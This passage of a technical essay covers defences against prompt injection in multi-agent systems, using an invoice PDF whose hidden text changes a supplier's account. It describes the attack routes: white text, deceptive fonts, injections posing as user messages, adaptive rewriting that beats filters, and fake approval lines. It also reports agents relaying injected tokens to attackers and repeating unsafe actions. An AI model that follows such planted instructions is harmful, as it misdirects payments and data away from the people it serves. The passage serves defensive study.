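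Some tasks need the document itself, so the layer has to clean it. Security products have long done this with a method called content disarm and reconstruction. A program takes the file apart and copies only permitted elements into a new file, leaving out scripts, embedded files and anything it doesn't recognise. This removes active content but usually keeps the text, including any injected instructions.

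To remove hidden text, the layer can build a new PDF from the visible page. It renders each page as an image, reads the image with OCR and stores the result as the new file's only text. This removes white text, switched-off layers and metadata. It also defeats deceptive fonts, because OCR reads the shapes on the page, not the character codes behind them. The program that opens the original is exposed to any malicious code in it, so the layer should run that program in a sandbox without network access.

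OCR can misread a digit during rebuilding, so a program should compare the amounts with the purchase order again. OCR can also pick up text that is almost white, as *PhantomLint* found. Most importantly, rebuilding doesn't change a false account number in ordinary black type.

### Deleting suspect text

The alternative is to keep the document and delete the injection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to do this. They took about 19,000 examples of a task with an accompanying text, inserted instructions from other examples at various positions in the text, and trained the model to return the text without them. DataFilter also receives the user's task, which helps it decide which instructions belong in the text.

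The table shows results for an agent running GPT-4o on AgentDojo. PromptArmor is a competing method that asks a large model to identify the injection and then deletes the matching text.

| Measure | No defence | PromptArmor | DataFilter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 81.4% | 72.2% | 79.4% |
| Attack success, plain instruction | 3.1% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Attack success, instruction posing as an important message from the user | 42.2% | 2.5% | 0.2% |

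DataFilter takes less than 0.6 seconds and costs less than $0.0005 per task. Attacks that addressed the filter directly succeeded at most 1% of the time. But a much stronger attacker, a language model that kept rewriting its injections with knowledge of the defence, succeeded 83% of the time against DataFilter, compared with 93% against PromptArmor and 100% with no defence. Wang and colleagues call this attacker an unrealistic worst case. Many of its successful injections posed as a necessary step in the user's task.

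DataFilter makes both kinds of error because planted instructions can be hard to tell from text that belongs in the document. In one test, a user asked for the ingredients of chocolate chip cookies from a file of recipes, and DataFilter deleted harmless steps from a carbonara recipe in the same file because they were phrased as commands. The user could still have got the ingredients, but an agent later given the cleaned file to publish would have received a recipe with missing steps. In another test, a user asked the agent to pay a bill that contained a planted order to transfer $30,000 to another account. DataFilter left the order in because people expect a bill to contain instructions to transfer money.

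An earlier version of the filter, which didn't receive the user's task, stopped every attack on AgentDojo but also deleted many harmless instructions. When agents hand off a document, a copy cleaned for the intake agent's task may lack something the purchasing agent needs, so the layer should clean the original again for each agent rather than pass one cleaned copy down the chain.

DataFilter also writes out the whole text again instead of cutting pieces from it. During development, it sometimes invented text to complete a passage after deleting an injection. Wang and colleagues trained it to avoid this, but a company that pays invoices should still check the result. An ordinary program can confirm that everything in the cleaned text appears in the original, in the same order.

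Later work relies less on a filter recognising every injection. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) deletes suspect text with fixed rules and separately checks where each action would send money or data. One rule, which fits the invoice's hidden line exactly, removes any claim that a payee's account has changed, along with the new account number. The system keeps the deleted text as evidence. In a test without the deletion step, a judge model approved a transfer to the attacker's account because the user had asked to pay a bill. With the step in place, the system refused the transfer without consulting the judge model, because the account appeared in the deleted text.

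SPILLWAY stopped every attack that used AgentDojo's standard injection, across three models and four groups of tasks. But one of its rules detects the markers this injection uses, so the result is weak evidence about deletion in general. A trained attacker's injections succeeded 0.6% of the time on average, though the researchers replayed them without letting the attacker adapt to SPILLWAY.

The check on destinations should stay effective for longer, because rewording an injection doesn't change the account it names. The check accepts an account if the user named it or if a trusted tool returned it in a field meant for accounts. Lim and colleagues assume that attackers can't write to such fields. In the invoice chain, that assumption fails when the intake agent copies the account number from the PDF into the account field of its record, so the check has to use the supplier list instead.

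Other results confirm that how well deletion works depends on the attacker and the text. *MINE* (2026) removes passages that don't fit the task, without any training. When an attacker who knew the method planted two on-topic passages, attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time on one dataset and 23.2% on another. A cruder method deletes single characters. According to *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), stripping the punctuation that attackers use to imitate field boundaries makes attacks less successful, but it also damages web addresses and file paths that agents need.

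### How many files people can review

A person can settle many of the cases that software can't, but only a limited number a day. The earlier detector flagged 303 of 10,000 files, which would take about 25 hours to review at five minutes each. If only one file in 10,000 is poisoned, the reviewer still spends about 18 hours to find, on average, less than one poisoned file.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn, as McKerchar does, that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions. This is plausible, but neither source gives an error rate for people reviewing poisoned documents. The cost rule still shows how low that rate would have to be.

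In the earlier example, allowing a poisoned invoice costs 1,000 on average, and quarantining one costs 10. If the only loss comes from reviewers who release a poisoned file to an agent with all its tools, the 10 implies that they do so once in 100 cases. Let e be the share of poisoned files they wrongly release. Quarantine then costs

1,000e × p + 12(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the file is poisoned. Read-only and block cost the same, about 25.7, when p is about 38%. At that point, quarantine is cheaper than both only if e is below about 5%, and if it isn't cheaper there, it isn't the cheapest verdict at any other value of p. With careless reviewers, the company would do better to use read-only mode for files below 38% and block the rest.

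The easiest way to protect reviewers' attention is to send them fewer files. Many flagged invoices don't need a person, because the typed record matches the purchase order and the payment goes to the account on file. L3M has a second model review any proposed action that it can neither undo nor confine in advance. The second model exchanges arguments with the agent, and a person decides only if the two still disagree. If nobody is available, L3M refuses the action by default. Eisenach and colleagues note that the agent's stated reasons may leave out where a value came from, so a reviewer should also see the file's evidence record.

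That record also makes each review shorter. If the screen shows the record next to the account number on file, a reviewer might decide in 30 seconds, and 303 files would take about two and a half hours. The screen should ask the clerk whether the supplier confirmed the change by phone. A clerk who is asked whether the reader copied the new account number correctly will compare it with the PDF and say yes, even if the PDF is malicious. The fallback in Untrusted Content Masking has the same weakness, because it relies on users not to approve malicious text.

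A company can measure its reviewers' error rate by adding harmless test files with planted account changes to the queue. If the reviewers catch all 59 of 59 test files, the company can be about 95% confident that they wrongly release fewer than 5% of such files.

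## Keeping the verdict attached as copies move between agents

A safety layer gives its verdict on one file, identified by its hash, but agents often pass on something they made from the file instead. In the invoice chain, the intake agent turns the PDF into a record, the purchasing agent may copy the new account number into the supplier list, and either might save a note for later sessions that the supplier has changed banks. Each of these items has its own hash, so a rule that blocks the PDF's hash won't block them.

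Digital signatures don't solve this. A signature proves which program wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since. But as Ouyang and Hou (2026) point out in *Memlineage*, an agent's summary of a poisoned page has a valid signature, because the agent really did write it. In their tests, a memory store that checked only signatures stopped one of three kinds of attack. In one kind it missed, the attacker plants material on outside pages and the agent writes the harmful entry itself while summarising them, so the attacker's own text is never stored. To catch this, the layer needs a record of what each item was made from.

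### How a taint label spreads

Microsoft offers such labels in FIDES, a feature of its Agent Framework for building agents. Every piece of content has two labels. The integrity label is trusted or untrusted. The confidentiality label is public, private or, for credentials and personal data, user identity. When a tool combines several inputs, its output normally gets the most restrictive value of each label. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted, and one private input makes it at least private. A summary of an untrusted email is therefore untrusted even if its wording looks harmless.

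Ordinary software sets the labels and checks them before each tool call, so the model can't remove them. Developers can block a tool once the agent's context contains anything untrusted, or once the context is too confidential for that tool. In Microsoft's example, an agent that sorts public bug reports reads one with a planted request for a secret file. The agent may open the file, but its context is then labeled private. The tool for posting public comments can run only in a public context, so if the agent tries to use it, the software blocks the call or asks a person to decide.

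In the invoice chain, the intake agent's record would inherit the PDF's untrusted label, and the payments agent would lose access to its payment tool when it read the record.

This protection depends on correct labels where data enters the system. A tool can declare a fixed integrity level for everything it returns, which overrides the labels of its inputs. Microsoft gives an internal database as an example of a trusted source. If the company declared its invoice database trusted, the false account number would be labeled trusted when retrieved, even if it was labeled untrusted when stored. The database should store a label with each record and return both together.

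The default settings also leave gaps. FIDES treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted but public, so secrets that a tool returns without a label are not protected against leaks. It treats other unlabelled content as trusted. If a handoff strips the labels and delivers the record as an ordinary message, the next agent could receive the attacker's number as trusted text. Ouyang and Hou also criticise Fides, the research design behind the feature, for not keeping labels when a model writes a new memory entry from old material. As of June 2026, Microsoft described the feature as experimental and offered it only for Python.

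### When nearly everything is tainted

Under the most-restrictive rule, the untrusted label can only spread. Microsoft acknowledges that a single untrusted bug report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it, but doesn't say how much work is lost. The problem is worse for a company that pays invoices, because every invoice comes from outside. Soon every record, supplier note and payment schedule is untrusted, and the label no longer helps anyone choose which ones to examine. Asking a clerk to approve every refused action would only overload the clerk.

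One remedy is to keep untrusted text out of the main agent's context. FIDES does this by default, replacing each untrusted tool result with a reference that an isolated reader can look up. This requires a second model call, and the reader's answer is still untrusted. Another remedy is to process each invoice in a fresh context, so that one supplier's text can't taint another supplier's record. A company can also estimate the effect of blocking in advance by running FIDES in a mode that tracks labels without blocking anything.

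Ouyang and Hou try to make the labels more selective. For each new memory entry, their system records which earlier entries influenced it and gives each link a weight between 0 and 1. Taint passes only along links whose weight is above a threshold. A summary that barely used an untrusted page can therefore stay clean, but a threshold that is too high lets poisoned text lose its label. In one simulation, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of

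0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22

With a threshold of 0.3, the label would disappear at the fifth rewriting. Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.10 for chains of that length.

They tested the system on six pairs of banking tasks and attacks in a deliberately vulnerable setup. All six attacks succeeded with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with the links. The sample is small, and they leave attackers who probe for the threshold to future work. The stricter rule is safer for the payments agent because a missing label can cost the whole payment.

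### Tracking a planted token from page to action

In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) measured how far injected text travels between agents. Each injection contained a unique token, called a canary, that software could search for. Wang logged whether an agent read the token, saved it to memory, passed it to a second agent through that memory, and sent it out with a tool. The study covers 950 runs on five models in March and April 2026, including runs without an attack for comparison.

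In the relay test, the first agent reads a poisoned web page and writes a summary to shared memory. The second agent reads the summary without ever opening the page, then emails a report. Both agents use the same model.

| Model | Runs in which the token entered memory |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |

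Whenever the token entered memory, it also reached the final action. The choice of model to write the summary therefore matters a great deal, because that summary determines what every later agent reads. The samples are small, so the results are compatible with true rates of 5% to 36% for GPT-5-mini and up to about 9% for the Claude models combined. All five models now have newer successors, so the rates are already dated.

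A zero means only that the summary did not contain the token. Wang's injections were blunt orders to send a report to an outside address, which a careful summariser has good reason to leave out. But a summary of an invoice should keep the account number, so the results are not evidence that a Claude model would drop the false one.

Wang also put the injection into PDFs, either as visible text at the end or as white text. Wang ran each combination of model and method only three times, so these results are preliminary.

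| Model | Text in the PDF | Token entered memory | Token reached the final action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | Visible | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | White | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Visible | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | White | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Visible | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | White | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Visible | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

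GPT-5-mini is missing from the table because it never opened the PDF, so its score of zero isn't a sign of resistance. Wang highlights the higher success rate of white text with GPT-4o-mini, but the difference is a single run. The safer conclusion is that text hidden from human readers still reached memory.

In another pilot test, the two agents used different models. When Claude Haiku wrote the summary, nothing reached the second agent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote it and Haiku read it, the token reached the outgoing report in two of three runs. Wang suggests that Haiku filters what it writes but not what it reads from memory.

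Another of Wang's tests complicates that explanation. When Wang placed an injection directly in memory, Haiku acted on it in none of 20 runs. DeepSeek had a similar split, acting on the injection in none of 24 runs with planted memory but in all 8 relay runs. Perhaps a handoff makes some injections stronger, because an instruction is more convincing once another agent has worked it into a summary. But the measure may overcount successful attacks, because it includes reports that merely quote the token. Wang checked 22 runs from the text tests for this error and found none, but doesn't mention a similar check of the PDF runs.

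A simple filter that searches for keywords before an agent saves anything to memory stopped all 12 of the PDF attacks Wang tried it on, but none of the web-relay attacks on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek. Wang attributes failures like this to defences that guard the wrong route, but the first agent writes to memory in both tests, so that doesn't explain the difference. A company should test such a filter on handoffs between its own agents before relying on it.

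### Tainted write, later read, high-risk action

A saved copy does no harm while it sits in storage. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* describes the danger as three events in a fixed order:

W(f, t₁) → R(f, t₂) → A(t₃), with t₁ < t₂ < t₃

W is a write of tainted text to a lasting store f, such as a file or a memory entry. R is a later read that brings the text into an agent's context, and A is a high-risk action by that agent. Weeks may pass between these events, and a different agent may perform each one. In the paper's closed tests on three agent frameworks, saved text could spread from agent to agent without human help after the first message.

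The harm requires all three events, so a control only has to prevent one of them.

| Control | What it does | Link it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed configuration | Prevents running agents from changing the files that define their identity and rules | The write |
| Typed memory | Keeps untrusted notes in a separate store, from which a program promotes only entries that meet fixed conditions | The path from the write to a later read |
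| Re-entry check | Refuses to load a tainted file into the context of an agent that still has high-risk tools | The read |
| Capability attenuation | Switches off high-risk tools after an untrusted read | The action |

Typed memory accepts an entry only if it has the right format, a permitted source, a limited scope, limited authority and an expiry date. The model may propose an entry but can't approve it. An order to pay someone would fail the format check, but a false account number would pass because it has the same format as a real one. The source condition has to stop the false number, by accepting account numbers only from the company's own verified list.

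The order of events matters because ordinary permissions apply equally to harmful and useful reads. In one framework, switching off messaging stopped the injected text from spreading, but it stayed in the agent's files. Switching off file writes kept the text out of the files but didn't stop it from spreading. Switching off both stopped the attack but prevented legitimate work. The re-entry check is more selective because ordinary programs may still read a tainted file.

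The check works only if the labels survive a restart and stay with the file itself. If the software ties a label to a file's name, renaming the file removes the label. The check also has to cover files that the agent's software loads automatically at startup.

In the invoice chain, the write is the intake agent saving its record, the read is the payments agent loading it, and the action is the transfer. The company could break the chain at the read by having a program compare the record with the purchase order and pass only the approved amount and supplier number to the payments agent.

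### What a recall has to reach

Sometimes a company learns that a document is poisoned only after agents have used it. It then needs a recall in the sense of a product recall, which withdraws the document and everything made from it. (This has nothing to do with a detector's recall.)

Many memory systems for agents mark an outdated fact as revoked but keep it for the record. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) loaded five such systems with an outdated company policy and its replacement, then asked agents to make decisions. The problem is closely related to recalling a poisoned document, but the study is only an analogue because the outdated policy was the company's own.

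Two of the systems returned both the revoked policy and the current one, though one did so only after the researchers changed a setting. Both systems ranked the revoked policy first. Agents using these systems took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). They never took it when a filter withheld revoked records. Telling the model to disregard outdated facts cut the rate only to 37.2%, since nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated.

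The filter worked much less well after an agent had recorded its action. In a test with simulated tools, a first agent took a dangerous action in 62 of 360 runs and recorded its decision in a journal. A second agent, asked a routine question, repeated the action in 42 of those 62 runs (67.7%). With the filter on at the second read, it still repeated the action in 13 (21.0%). The filter withheld the revoked policy but not the journal, which the store held as a current record.

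The size of this effect depends on how a system saves journals. In another test, the researchers stored agents' unsafe decisions directly. Three agents used the store in turn, with the filter on, and acted unsafely in 71.6%, 79.5% and 83.1% of runs. When the memory system's own software processed the journals, it kept only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded, and the rates were 7.5%, 7.8% and 12.8%. An application that deliberately logs every agent's decisions is closer to the first case.

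A second opinion from another agent helps little if that agent reads the same store. A reviewer agent with its own question also chose the unsafe action in 341 of the 354 runs (96.3%) where the first agent chose it. In a version without the journal, the reviewer still agreed 81.7% of the time. When the filter covered every agent's reads from the start, no agent acted unsafely in any of 810 runs.

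A recall has to reach the original document and the summaries, memory entries, journals and decisions derived from it. The store has to withhold all of these from every agent that reads from the store. Deleting them would destroy evidence, so it is better to keep them where only investigators can read them.

The company can't identify poisoned copies by age. Shen and colleagues built a guard that looks for conflicting records and, when their dates are available, withholds the older one. That is sensible for an outdated policy. In the supplier's case, it would withhold the real account number and keep the attacker's, which is newer.

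### How a restriction becomes advice

A restriction can also get lost when an agent summarises it. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), Sun, Wang and colleagues tested this on artificial office tasks, such as sharing a document that still needs security approval. A reviewer model first correctly identified the missing approval. A third model then read a handoff describing the situation and chose an action without access to the full policy. The main test had 1,296 runs on six model configurations.

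| How the handoff was written | Restriction weakened or lost | Forbidden action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction stated directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that keeps a fixed structure | 27.8% | 0% |
| Existing plan placed before the restriction | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Several rounds of summarising | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Handoffs often still mentioned the restriction but no longer presented it as binding. In one example, the handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the next agent asked to send the document anyway. A check that only searched for the word "approval" would have passed that handoff.

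These rates are not estimates for ordinary workplaces, because the researchers designed several of the handoffs to put pressure on the restriction and told the acting model not to let mere caveats stop it from acting. The tasks also involved approvals rather than security verdicts. Still, "read-only because of a suspected injection" could easily turn into "the invoice may need checking" in the same way.

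In a second test, Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs by adding four fields: that the action must stop, what has to happen first, who can approve it, and what to do in the meantime. They gave each of 64 handoffs to two model configurations, for 128 runs per version. Adding all four fields cut the share of runs with a forbidden action from 85.2% to 0%. The share was 7.0% when only the stop field was missing, and 0% when any one of the other three was missing.

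The explicit stop seems to account for most of the reduction in forbidden actions. In a separate comparison, adding only that field cut them from 81.2% to 0%, while adding only the missing condition left them at 73.4%.

Telling the acting model to check for authorisation also worked, cutting forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. But it did not fix the handoff, so if the agent passed the same text on, the next agent would need the same instruction to be safe.

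### What the next agent should receive

The software should attach the verdict to every copy as a separate record with fixed fields. Suppose the layer gave the supplier's PDF a read-only verdict. The intake agent's record would then travel with these entries:

| Field | Entry for the invoice record |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Read-only; no payment from this record |
| Reason | Hidden text about payment details in the original |
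| Source | Hash of the PDF, the sender's address, and the agent that wrote this record |
| Permitted uses | Compare the amount and due date with the purchase order; report differences |
| Who can lift the restriction | An accounts clerk, after phoning the supplier on the number on file |
| Next step | Ask the clerk to make that call |
| Expiry | Permission to read ends after seven days; the payment ban stays until the clerk lifts it |

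The expiry date should apply only to permissions, not to restrictions. If the payment ban lapsed after seven days, an attacker would only have to wait. A clearance should expire because a later check may find something the first one missed.

The next agent's model can read the record but must not copy it. If the model rewrites the record in a summary, the restriction can weaken, as it did in Sun and colleagues' tests. The software should copy the fields unchanged and enforce them when the agent calls a tool. The model needs the record mainly to understand why the payment tool is off and what it may do instead.

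An attacker could also write a fake verdict into a document, such as a line claiming that the security team has approved the file. The software should therefore accept verdicts only from the separate record and ignore any in the document's text. Signing the record helps reveal tampering. In Ouyang and Hou's design, the signature on a memory entry covers its trust level and list of sources, so changing either invalidates the signature.

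A summary that draws on several documents needs to list all their sources and carry the strictest combination of their permitted uses. A monthly report made from 50 invoices would list 50 hashes, which a program can search easily even though people would find them tedious to read.

### Quarantining the agent that read the file

Recalling the stored copies isn't enough, because an agent that read one may still have the poisoned text in its context. The company should stop that agent, preserve its logs and context for investigators, and give its work to a new instance with an empty context. The new instance must not load the old one's notes until someone has checked them.

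*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposal from October 2026, describes how to announce such a quarantine to the rest of the system. A monitoring program that detects a possible injection marks the agent as under review. A coordinator compares this warning with other evidence and can then quarantine the agent, restrict its permissions or return it to normal. Programs that assign work read the new status and send tasks to other agents. The suspect agent can't clear its own status, and a monitoring program can't overrule a human operator.

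The protocol only reports a status, so it doesn't stop the agent by itself. An operator may revoke the agent's credential for reporting to the status server, which prevents it from sending false reports. But that credential is separate from the ones the agent uses to send email or move money. The company has to revoke those too, or a quarantined payments agent could keep making payments.

Early quarantine is better, but a late one can still be worthwhile. In Wang's successful attacks, GPT-4o-mini typically took the harmful action one step after reading the injection, but some DeepSeek runs took as many as 12 steps and completed the user's task first. An agent that has behaved normally since reading the PDF could therefore still act on the injection.

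Completing the task doesn't prove the agent was safe either. In some of Wang's tests, the agent sent the correct report to the right person and then sent a second report to the attacker, so investigators need to check everything the agent sent.

The quarantine should cover every agent that read the PDF or a copy containing the suspect text. An agent that received only "match" or "no match" from an ordinary program can keep working.

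### The invoice's copies after a late detection

Suppose the detector misses the hidden line on Monday and the layer allows the PDF. The intake agent writes its record, and the purchasing agent updates the supplier list and saves a note about the change. The payments agent schedules a transfer for Friday. On Thursday the supplier mentions on the phone that it has not changed banks.

The company should first suspend all payments to the new account and take the payment tool away from the agents involved. It can then use the PDF's hash to find everything derived from the PDF.

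| Copy | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The PDF, in the mailbox and any file store | Block its hash and keep one copy for investigators |
| The intake agent's record | Withhold it from all agents and build a new one from checked fields |
| The supplier list | Restore the account number from before Monday and confirm it with the supplier |
| The purchasing agent's note and journal | Withhold both at every read |
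| The payment schedule | Cancel the transfer and schedule a new one to the old account |
| Summaries sent to employees | Tell each recipient directly that the account number is false |
| The agents' contexts | Save them for investigators and restart the agents with empty ones |

The supplier list needs the most care because agents and clerks rely on it for every other check. If the false number stays there, the next genuine invoice will fail the comparison, or the company will send the payment to the attacker.

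The number of suspect records depends on how many invoices the intake agent processed in each context. Suppose it processed 200 in one context and the poisoned one was number 50. Its text could have influenced that record and the 150 that followed, so someone has to check 151 records. If every invoice had its own context, only one record would be suspect at this stage. In either case, the company needs the hash of the particular source to narrow the search, because all 200 invoices came from outside and would have the same "untrusted" label.

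The links between copies may also be incomplete, for example if an employee pasted the number into a spreadsheet. The company should therefore search all its systems for the account number. In Wang's study, a program that matched words in an agent's tool calls with text the agent had read earlier found the correct path in all 22 compromised runs. An account number is easier to match, provided the search ignores spaces and punctuation. The search would miss a note that says only "use the supplier's new bank details", so the company needs the derivation links as well.

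If the transfer has already gone out, the company has to call its bank, because changing its own records won't bring the money back.

The company can rehearse all this with a harmless test invoice that contains a unique, invalid account number. After the agents have processed it in a test copy of the system, staff search every store for the number and compare the results with the list of derived copies. A real recall would have missed any copy that isn't on the list.
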